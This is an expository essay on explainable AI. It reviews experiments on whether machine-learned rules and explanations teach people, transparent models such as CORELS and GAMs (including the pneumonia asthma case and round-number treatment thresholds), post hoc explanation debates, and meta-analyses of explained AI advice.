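A student who knows Prolog can apply Metagol's rules without knowing what they describe. To check whether X and Y are exothermic, the student looks up what X turns into and what those substances turn into, then sees whether Y is in the second set. This is instrumental understanding, like the pump employee's. The experiment shows that the rules were much easier to follow than to discover, which is useful but isn't evidence of insight.

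The students may not even have had to remember the rules. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the page with the first question repeated the facts and the program, although people were supposed to answer without seeing them again. The chemistry experiment presented its rules in a similar way.

That earlier experiment provides some evidence against the objection. Seventy-eight students read short programs that defined four family relations, each called only "p". They answered seven questions about each relation and had to give it a meaningful name. For all four relations, students who named the relation correctly scored higher on the questions about it.

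| Relation | Average score with the correct name | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46 students) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50 students) | 5.04 (23 students) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54 students) | 5.78 (18 students) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32 students) | 3.08 (39 students) |

In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote down names for the relations before answering, although nobody had asked them to. They presumably did this because "is John Harry's grandfather?" is easier to answer than the question they were given. Recognising a grandparent should have made no difference to students who were working mechanically, which suggests that not all of them were.

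But the table doesn't show that recognising the relation caused the higher scores. Stronger students may have been better at both tasks, and Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that working through the questions may have helped people find the name. They also randomly assigned some students to think of a name before the questions and others afterwards, and naming first did not generally help.

Students who misnamed the grandparent relation still averaged 5.04 out of 7, close to the 5.24 that students scored on the chemistry problem, which had the same structure. Some of the wrong names, such as "grandfather", were close, so these students had some understanding of the relation. Still, students can evidently score about 5 without quite grasping the concept. It would have been more revealing to ask the chemistry students whether the rules reminded them of anything, or how the rules would have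 to change if a pair needed three reactions in a row.

### The Island Game

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues studied whether a correct explanation could also do harm. They began with three trials of noughts and crosses, involving university students, German schoolchildren and online workers. Explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers thought that most of the adults already played too well to improve, while the children were given more information than they could take in.

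They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which is played on a map of three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the original game's nine squares, and the winning sets to its lines.

Players first chose moves in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and learning which was right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers derived from rules learned by a program called MIPlain. The final test used rotated and flipped versions of the original 15 positions.

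In MIPlain's rules, a player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs, since the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with none. To win in three, the player should make one pair, which forces the opponent to block, and choose it so that the next move creates two more.

The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. On positions that could be won in two moves, those who had seen explanations did better than those who had taught themselves (*p* = 0.028). Explanations didn't help with wins in one move. For wins in three, the two groups started level, and the group with explanations then got worse (*p* = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit, because only the harmful effect would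 remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

Ai and colleagues account for these results with a "cognitive window", which has two bounds. One limits how long a set of rules people can learn. MIPlain builds each rule by filling in a template, and the number of possible programs with *n* rules is

*B* = (*m* × *p*ʲ⁺¹)ⁿ

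where *m* is the number of templates, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so every additional rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. With two rules there are 1,024 possible programs, and with four there are about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. The researchers predict that an explanation will do harm if it exceeds what the group can search.

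The other bound concerns the effort of using a rule. The researchers estimate this by counting the symbols a player has to keep track of. A board takes 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out a single move takes 34. They expect no benefit if following an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. This fits the wins in one move, where "choose the move that wins" saves no work. Counting pairs saves work on longer wins because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply.

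A long explanation can be worse than none because people may learn only part of it. A player who remembers "make a pair" but forgets what the pair is for could choose worse moves than a player who looks ahead without help. The researchers explained the harm by a limit on how many rules people could learn, but they estimated that limit from written answers in the same study, at two rules for the online workers and four for a small group of students. Such limits are a plausible explanation, but they still need to be tested in a trial where researchers set the limit first and use it to predict the result.

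Players wrote descriptions of the strategy behind some of their moves, and the researchers graded these by whether they stated the right ideas in the right order or explained why those ideas worked. Better descriptions generally went with better play. But in a separate group of online players who had seen the explanations, 17 of the 19 correct moves on two-move wins came with a poor description. Those players may have disliked typing, or they may have recognized the right moves without being able to say why they were right.

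### Teaching people to find faults

The studies so far used explanations that researchers had written or adapted by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this work instead. The task was to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault.

In their main task, an electrical circuit has one broken gate, and a light bulb is off. The participant can supply power at a labelled point. The bulb comes on if the fault lies before that point and stays off if the fault lies after it. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as it can. Two other tasks, finding a blockage in a network of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, have the same structure, so the researchers could also check whether what people learned in one task carried over to another.

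They scored each choice by the information it would provide on average. If the smaller group contains a fraction *p* of the possible faults, the score is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four has *p* = ½ and gives 1 bit, the information in a fair yes-or-no question. Three halvings are enough to find the fault. A test that separates one fault from the other seven has *p* = ⅛ and gives about 0.54 bits. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem scored 1.

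This rule gives sensible partial credit, but it is lenient. Someone who picks the one-and-seven split, the least informative of the useful tests, gets more than half marks. In a plain chain of eight gates with a test point between each pair of neighbours, random choices would average 0.80. That leaves little room for an explanation to raise the score, at least on simple problems.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144. Forty taught themselves from examples with feedback, 62 also received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The experts used three sentences to explain how to choose a test, advising people to note the sizes of the two groups for every possible test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version introduced four named strategies, including a "Circuit Divider"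 and an "Optimal Test Finder", then gave five numbered steps with further points beneath them.

In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on any of the three tasks. They then looked at subgroups, and among the 56 people who did well on their first trial, those given expert explanations outperformed both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over self-teaching.

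The subgroup result justifies little more than another study. Fifty-six people in three conditions is an average of fewer than 20 per condition, and small samples often produce exaggerated effects. The trials used to identify strong starters also came after the lessons, so the explanation someone read may have influenced whether they counted as one. When the results were split further by reading time, the expert texts helped slower readers on the list task but quick readers on difficult water-pipe problems. This odd pattern could reflect a real benefit or chance.

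The trial gives clearer reason to check a language model's rating of an explanation against what people can do after reading it. Three models had rated the longer texts above compact hand-written templates from earlier studies, including the Island Game, although some of those templates had helped people learn. The models used the short expert texts as reference answers and did not rate them against the others. They also gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation whose method fails on branching circuits. Human experts checked the final texts for errors of this kind. The models in the trial, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may write better lessons, but a high rating from a model would still need to be checked.

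### Choosing what to test

Other tests ask people to predict the system's output, work after the system has been taken away, solve a different kind of problem, or return after a delay. The pump employee who memorised the two thresholds and the mechanic who diagnoses cavitation by ear would perform very differently on these tests.

| Test | Employee | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the alarm will sound | Passes | May fail |
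| Judge ordinary cold-water pumps with the system off | Passes | Passes |
| Judge the hot-water line with the system off | Fails | Passes |
| Judge a ship's propeller | Fails | May pass |
| Judge cold-water pumps again after six months | Passes if they remember two numbers | Passes |

Predicting the model's output is a good test of whether someone understands the model, which may be what an auditor needs. It is weak evidence that they understand the domain, as the employee's success shows. It can also overstate how well they understand the model. If a system is right about 95% of pumps, an expert who knows nothing about the software can predict 95% of its recommendations just by judging the pumps correctly. Cases where the system is wrong are the informative ones, because only someone who understands the system will predict its mistakes.

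Withdrawing the aid is the test closest to the workplace situation that matters, in which the system is down and someone still has to decide. If people then perform better than they did before they had the system, they have learned something. But they may have learned it from practice or from outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after each decision. Experiments with AI advice therefore also need a group that receives the advice without the explanations, so that researchers can tell what the explanations added.

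Transfer is harder to achieve by rote, since a rule about inlet pressure can't be applied to a propeller that has no inlet. Success is strong evidence that people grasped the structure of the problem. Failure is harder to interpret, because people may understand the original problem but not notice that the new one resembles it. The Island Game relies on this, since many adults who can play noughts and crosses don't recognise it on a map of islands. An experimenter can point out the resemblance and test again to separate people who missed the connection from those who had nothing to transfer.

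Ai and colleagues' study of sequential teaching tested whether an explanation of one task helped people learn another. People with no programming background used a balance scale to put fruit in order of weight. Some first learned to merge two ordered rows into one, and others began by sorting a jumbled row. Some also received explanations of merging, but nobody received an explanation of sorting. Learning to merge first led to better sorting, and the explanations of merging also contributed to better sorting. The researchers recorded which pieces of fruit people compared, because such a record can show how someone reached an answer, while a score can't. When they matched these sequences to known sorting algorithms, they found that some people had rediscovered the strategy of sorting small groups and merging them.

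A delayed test shows whether the learning lasts. The chemistry experiment took about 20 minutes and the Island Game sessions were meant to last no more than an hour, so their results could partly reflect what was still fresh in people's minds. But lasting memory doesn't prove understanding, since the employee might remember "half a bar" for years without understanding it. Someone who once understood cavitation might also forget the details after a year without seeing a case, and then need only a brief reminder.

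Asking people how well they understand is unreliable because they can be badly wrong, though it is much easier than testing them. For the pumps, a convincing test would be to give two groups of new employees the same records and feedback, but only one group the explanations. A month later, with the system off, both groups would judge pumps on hot and cold lines. If the explanations had taught only the threshold, the groups might differ on the cold pumps but would make the same mistakes on the hot ones.

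## Can transparent models help people understand patterns in data?

The researchers who taught students logic rules about exothermic pairs invented the chemistry, so they knew the rules were right. A hospital with ten years of patient records doesn't know in advance which patterns are real. Someone who fits a transparent model to those records and reads it may hope to discover something nobody had noticed. The computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Rich Caruana have argued that people can make discoveries this way.

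### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a transparent model might find it too. Many people believe instead that opaque models find subtle patterns that simpler ones miss. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. She writes that simple and complex models often differ little in accuracy on such data.

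One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release. It needs more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm that she helped develop, produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

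CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(fraction of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of adding a rule. Take some invented numbers and let λ be 0.01. A list of three rules that gets 34% of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules that gets 31% wrong scores 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, so CORELS prefers the shorter list. Finding the best list is a hard computation, which is one reason why people settle for opaque models.

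Rudin came to this work through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that included accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the results, finding problems in the data, dropping false assumptions about where the data had come from, and trying again. This is one researcher's account of her own project, but it describes a plausible way for builders to learn something from a readable model.

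### How a generalised additive model works

Caruana favours the generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

The features are *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, and E[*y*] is the expected outcome under the model. β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient dies, E[*y*] is a probability *p*, and *g* converts it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the baseline and the values of the curves add up to *s*, then *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

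Suppose the baseline is −2.2, having asthma subtracts 0.3, and being 86 years old adds 0.35. With these invented numbers, the model would make the following predictions.

| Patient | Total score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Average in every respect | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Has asthma | −2.2 − 0.3 = −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Is 86 years old | −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Is 86 and has asthma | −2.2 + 0.35 − 0.3 = −2.15 | 10.4% |

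Asthma adds −0.3 whatever the patient's age, so a reader can look at one curve at a time. But some features do work in combination, so Caruana uses a version that can add terms for pairs of features, shown as heat maps. In his pneumonia model, for example, cancer raises the risk most for the youngest adults. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal that models of this kind are as accurate as opaque ones and put "the human expert back in the loop".

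### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based system in the same project learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

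The rule that asthmatics with pneumonia were less likely than average to die was true of the patients in the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of this rule would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

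*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used a GAM to reanalyze the records of 14,199 of these patients. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The GAM with pairs scored 0.858, slightly ahead of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, at 0.846. The GAM showed the same asthma pattern and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. In the abstract of a 2017 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

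The curves showed surprising patterns, but readers needed outside knowledge to explain them. A person who knew nothing about medicine could have read the asthma term correctly and still concluded that asthma protects the lungs. To see the mistake, a reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treat asthmatics differently. Hospital treatment may not be the only reason for the pattern, since *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues only suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was responsible, and they called for further investigation.

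The same thing could happen at a factory that inspects its oldest pumps every morning and the others once a month. Its records may show that old pumps fail less often, and a GAM trained on them would then show the risk of failure falling with age. If a manager stopped the daily inspections because of that curve, the old pumps would soon start to break.

Whether such a pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know what would happen without that care. It's easy to edit the model for the doctor by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But if hospitals gave nearly all asthmatics extra care, the records can't show how far to raise it, so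 an expert has to supply the number.

Some of the model's curves reflect how staff kept the records. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because no patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as 0. Other curves agree with medical knowledge, such as the one showing a steep rise in risk with a fever above 40.5 °C. The data contain patterns from disease, treatment and record-keeping, and the model plots them all in the same way.

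Caruana and colleagues described their own observations. They did not test whether studying the curves helped doctors judge new patients better, which they would have needed to do to measure the explanatory effect. Their work shows that experts can learn something from a transparent model, but not how often they will.

### Treatment thresholds at round numbers

A more recent discovery, reported in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), started from the same kind of oddity. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues reasoned that a disease's danger should usually change smoothly as a blood test gets worse, so if the death rate jumps or falls at a round number, the likely cause is something people do at that number.

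A drop in a risk curve can be a sign that treatment starts too late. Suppose that without treatment, the risk of death is 4% when a blood test reads 1 and rises by 4 percentage points with each additional unit. With treatment, it is always 10%. It would be best to start treating at 2.5, where the two risks are equal. If doctors wait until 4 because it is easy to remember, the death rate will climb to almost 16% just below 4 and then drop to 10%.

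Lengerich and colleagues wrote two automatic tests to find such places in a GAM's curves. The first looks for jumps by calculating

*T* = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with a straight line in place of the jump)

A large *T* means the jump fits the patients' outcomes much better than a smooth change would. The second test checks for curves that rise to a peak and then fall. It does not check for valleys, because many measurements have a healthy middle range.

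The researchers applied the method to three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, spanning about three decades. In the newest set, of 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest for patients with a moderately raised level of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre. Patients with even higher levels were at lower risk. Sodium showed a similar pattern, with risk rising as levels went above the healthy range and then falling at 150 milliequivalents per litre, so that patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145.

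The researchers then checked which treatments the patients had received. Use of continuous kidney replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6, and treatment with water and electrolytes increased at the sodium threshold. This evidence makes the explanation more convincing than the one for chest pain, because the treatment records could have shown no change at those levels.

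This still doesn't show that earlier dialysis would save lives, because many people with very high creatinine may have lived with kidney disease for years and be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just begun to fail. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the decades, although the one at 80 remained.

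Caruana said in his 2022 talk that jumps at round numbers are almost always effects of human behaviour or policy. Someone who understands this can apply it elsewhere. For example, if the failure rate of a factory's pumps drops at exactly ten years, an engineer should check the maintenance manual's instructions for ten-year-old pumps before looking for a physical cause.

### Different models that fit equally well

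Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Rudin uses this effect to argue for transparent models. She reasons that if many varied models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple.

But the effect also makes it harder to learn from whichever model one happens to read. Imagine two gauges, A and B, on the same inlet pipe that have always agreed. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which their readings have fallen below normal. These four formulas give every pump in the records the same danger score:

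- 2*a*
- 2*b*
- *a* + *b*
- 5*a* − 3*b*

In the first formula, only gauge A matters, and in the second, only gauge B does. In the last, a low reading on gauge B would even be reassuring. No amount of data from working gauges can show which formula is right. If gauge A breaks and falsely shows a fall of 1, the four formulas give scores of 2, 0, 1 and 5.

Medical features are rarely perfectly correlated, but many rise and fall together, so a model can attribute risk to them in several different ways with little loss of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their curves would change if someone added or removed a related feature and retrained the model. For instance, they noticed a small jump in pneumonia risk at age 67 and wondered whether retirement and changes in health insurance explained it. It could also have come from chance, another feature or something nobody had recorded.

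Rudin replies that instability is not necessarily bad, since having many good models lets experts choose one they find interpretable. That is a good answer for someone who needs a tool for making predictions. But experts may choose the model that agrees with what they already believe, which is a risk for someone who wants to learn from the data. An expert who chose this way in the 1990s might well have rejected the model with the asthma rule.

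It seems safer to check whether a pattern appears in many different models. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the apparent protection from asthma, chest pain and lung disease does not depend on the type of model or the algorithm. This is good evidence that the pattern is in the data, but it doesn't show what causes it, and all of these models would be equally misleading about an untreated asthmatic.

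### What people do with a model they can read

The people who found the asthma pattern were experts looking for surprises. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied what ordinary people do with a readable model. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

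In the first experiment, some participants worked with a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others worked with one that used eight. Only some participants could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

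People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, where that would have helped them. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who couldn't.

The later experiments suggest that people who saw the formula did worse because they were probably too busy with the numbers to notice the apartment's extra bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula was then essentially no longer a disadvantage. In a factory, it may therefore help to have engineers look at the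 pump before they look at the model.

These participants were online workers, and the experiments measured decisions they made with the model present, so the results don't show whether anyone learned about apartment prices. The results do show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still not use that understanding to catch its mistakes.

Professionals can misread models too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who included Caruana, studied how data scientists used charts from GAMs and from SHAP, a tool that calculates feature attributions. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

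### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Readers can make mistakes even with a transparent model, but explanations of an opaque model add another source of error because the explanations themselves may be false. Rudin argues that we should stop relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation agrees with the original model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

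An explanation that matches a model's predictions nearly every time can still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, and both are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race. A judge who relied on the second model as an explanation would conclude that the first had predicted an arrest because the defendant was black, although it never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

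Other critics say that post hoc explanations are rationalisations, like the reasons a person makes up after acting on impulse. In their view, these explanations make people feel they have understood something when they really haven't.

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that these explanations are inaccurate but denies that this makes them useless. His main example is LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a system recommended stopping pump 4, LIME would make many slightly altered copies of the pump's readings and run the system on each copy. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the sum show which readings mattered for this pump.

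LIME describes the system as calculating a weighted sum, which it doesn't, but Fleisher compares this description with the useful falsehoods that Elgin finds in science. His examples include the ideal gas law and a model of why vampire bats share food. The bat model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove distractions and let biologists see how sharing can benefit a bat when others share in return. Fleisher argues that LIME does something similar by leaving out features that made little difference and drawing attention to those that mattered.

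This is a good answer to the charge that an explanation must copy the model's calculation. It is a weaker answer to Rudin's example about race, where the explanation is wrong about what it is supposed to identify. LIME has some protection against that mistake because it changes the inputs and measures how the predictions change, whereas a summary of past predictions only shows correlations. Physicists also know when the ideal gas law stops working. LIME's users can check how often its weighted sum agrees with the system on the altered copies, but they may know little about how well it agrees on pumps that differ more from pump 4.

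A rough explanation may be enough to find a bad pattern. Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. Rudin makes a similar concession about a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. If someone had applied LIME to the pneumonia network in the 1990s, it might well have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could then have worked out why.

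### When a pattern is evidence about the world

The asthma rule was fully transparent, but it still misled anyone who took it as a fact about asthma. Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is often limited by "link uncertainty" rather than by a model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to describe. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. To learn about real cities from it, we need evidence about how people choose where to live, not the details of the program.

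In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) agree that a model needs such evidence but doubt that it is enough. AlphaFold 2 is closely linked to a huge amount of good data, but its predictions don't explain why a protein folds as it does.

Boge and Mosig think that explanation methods can help people understand patterns in data if they reveal what information a model has found there. Particle physicists trained a neural network to pick out interesting events. Its performance collapsed when they removed the information about certain physical quantities from its data, but hardly improved when they instead gave it those quantities directly. The network had evidently learned to derive those quantities from its data, and the physicists discovered this without looking inside it. Other researchers have extracted concepts from game-playing networks.

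Such a method produces a clue. Someone has to combine it with knowledge of the subject to form a hypothesis, and Boge and Mosig insist that the hypothesis must then face a test it could fail. They compare this with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, James Lind showed in a trial that lemons cured sailors of the disease. But for more than a century the cure sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. The navy had been boiling the juice, storing it in copper or replacing the lemons with West Indian limes, and each of these practices reduced the vitamin C. Once chemists had identified the vitamin, they could explain the failures and manufacture the cure cheaply. Until then, people knew only that lemons cure scurvy, which put them in the same position as the pump employee on the hot-water line.

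A good test separates a hypothesis from its rivals. Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains new evidence *E*, given what people already know, *B*:

[P(*H* | *E*, *B*) − P(*H* | not *E*, *B*)] / [P(*H* | *E*, *B*) + P(*H* | not *E*, *B*)]

The result is 1 if *H* explains the evidence perfectly, 0 if *H* is irrelevant to the evidence, and −1 if *H* would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence.

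We can apply this to asthma with invented numbers. Let *H* be the hypothesis that extra care explains the low death rate, and suppose its only rival, that asthma itself protects people, seems equally likely at first. The new evidence *E* is that asthmatics who received only ordinary care died more often than other patients. If *E* has a 90% chance of appearing when *H* is true and a 10% chance when the rival is true, finding *E* raises the probability of *H* from 50% to 90%, and failing to find it lowers the probability to 10%. The measure gives (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 for *H* and −0.8 for its rival. A second GAM trained on the same records would not help distinguish the hypotheses, because it would show the same low death rate, which both already explain.

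In one real case, researchers trained a network to recognise tissue images that contain tumours, and used a heat map to show which parts of each image had influenced it. The obvious hypothesis was that the bright areas of the map were tumours, but the network might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels in the image. Looking at the image again couldn't settle the question, so the researchers stained the tissue itself, which is a standard laboratory method for identifying cancer, and the results matched the map. Boge and Mosig point out that this taught people about the network, since pathologists already knew what tumours were.

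Drug research comes closer to a discovery about the world. Some compounds act on two targets in the body, which can be useful, and chemists want to know which molecular features cause this. Feldmann and Bajorath trained classifiers to recognise such compounds for one pair of targets, but the classifiers typically did no better than guessing on a different pair. This suggests that no general feature makes a compound act on two targets, and that chemists should look for features specific to each pair. Feldmann and colleagues then used feature attributions to search for these specific features. If the attributions highlight a particular group of atoms, chemists can make a new compound containing that group and test which targets the compound binds to.

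## Do people decide better when an AI's advice comes with an explanation?

Most experiments on explained advice test decision support, measuring how often people choose correctly while the advice is in front of them. The participants are in the position of an engineer who may have a minute or two to decide whether to stop a pump, as a monitoring system has just recommended, rather than a chemist who can spend months testing a clue from an explanation. Some of these experiments seem to show that explanations work and others that they are useless or harmful, but often the researchers were comparing different things.

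### Better than what?

Suppose engineers working alone judge 70% of pumps correctly, and the monitoring system classifies 80% correctly. Engineers who see the system's recommendation with an explanation get 77% right, while others who see only the recommendation get 76%.

Explained advice raised accuracy by seven points, of which six came from the advice and only one from the explanation. The factory would have done better, at 80%, by letting the system decide. The human–AI synergy, which is researchers' term for how much a person and a system together outperform the better of the two alone, was therefore −3 points.

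Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies that had reported benefits from explained advice and found that in nearly all of them, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study, people judging the nutritional content of meals were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. In the experiments on New York apartment prices, people's average error fell from $331,000 to $232,000 with a model's help, but the model's own average error was $200,000.

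When an AI system is more accurate than the people it advises, they can improve just by always following its recommendations. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all, leaving aside law and ethics. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accept comparing people who have AI advice with unaided people where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that a person may be worth including to catch rare but disastrous errors, even if average accuracy falls slightly.

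Synergy is possible even when the system is more accurate than the engineers. The system misjudges 20 of every 100 pumps. If the engineers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they would judge about 14 of those 20 correctly on their own, so someone who always knew whom to trust could reach 94%. The engineers who scored 77% might have corrected 6 of the system's errors and wrongly overruled it on 9 pumps, since 80 + 6 − 9 = 77. An explanation can help by raising the 6 or lowering the 9, as long as it doesn't worsen the other number by as much.

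### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. The meta-analyses on explained advice use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by five points.

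Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) published the earliest of these analyses, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They started with 393 articles, but only nine reported the data they needed. People given advice with explanations did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.59, from 33 comparisons), but hardly any better than people given advice without explanations (*g* = 0.07, from 11 comparisons). The 95% confidence interval for the second difference ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data were compatible with a slight harm or a modest benefit.

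Schemmer and colleagues also found that people given explained advice did much better than unaided people on tasks with text (0.72), but no better on tasks with tables of data (0.01). Seven of the eight comparisons with tables involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, which is hard for both people and machines. That difficulty could explain the result as well as the data format could, so the result may not apply to an engineer who reads gauges.

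Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covered three times as many articles. The 27 articles contained 33 studies in which people chose between options and were right or wrong. People again performed better with explained advice than with no advice (*g* = 0.52, about 4,600 participants). Compared with unexplained advice, the gain was 0.09 (interval from 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). That is statistically significant but less than one point if scores have a standard deviation of 10.

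Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants removed after the experiment began. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with unaided people showed no such pattern, so the benefit of the advice is better supported than that of the explanation.

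The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the system to give another answer. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task, which a comparison of broad types would miss.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis is the main source on synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, with 370 effect sizes, and includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant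 difference.

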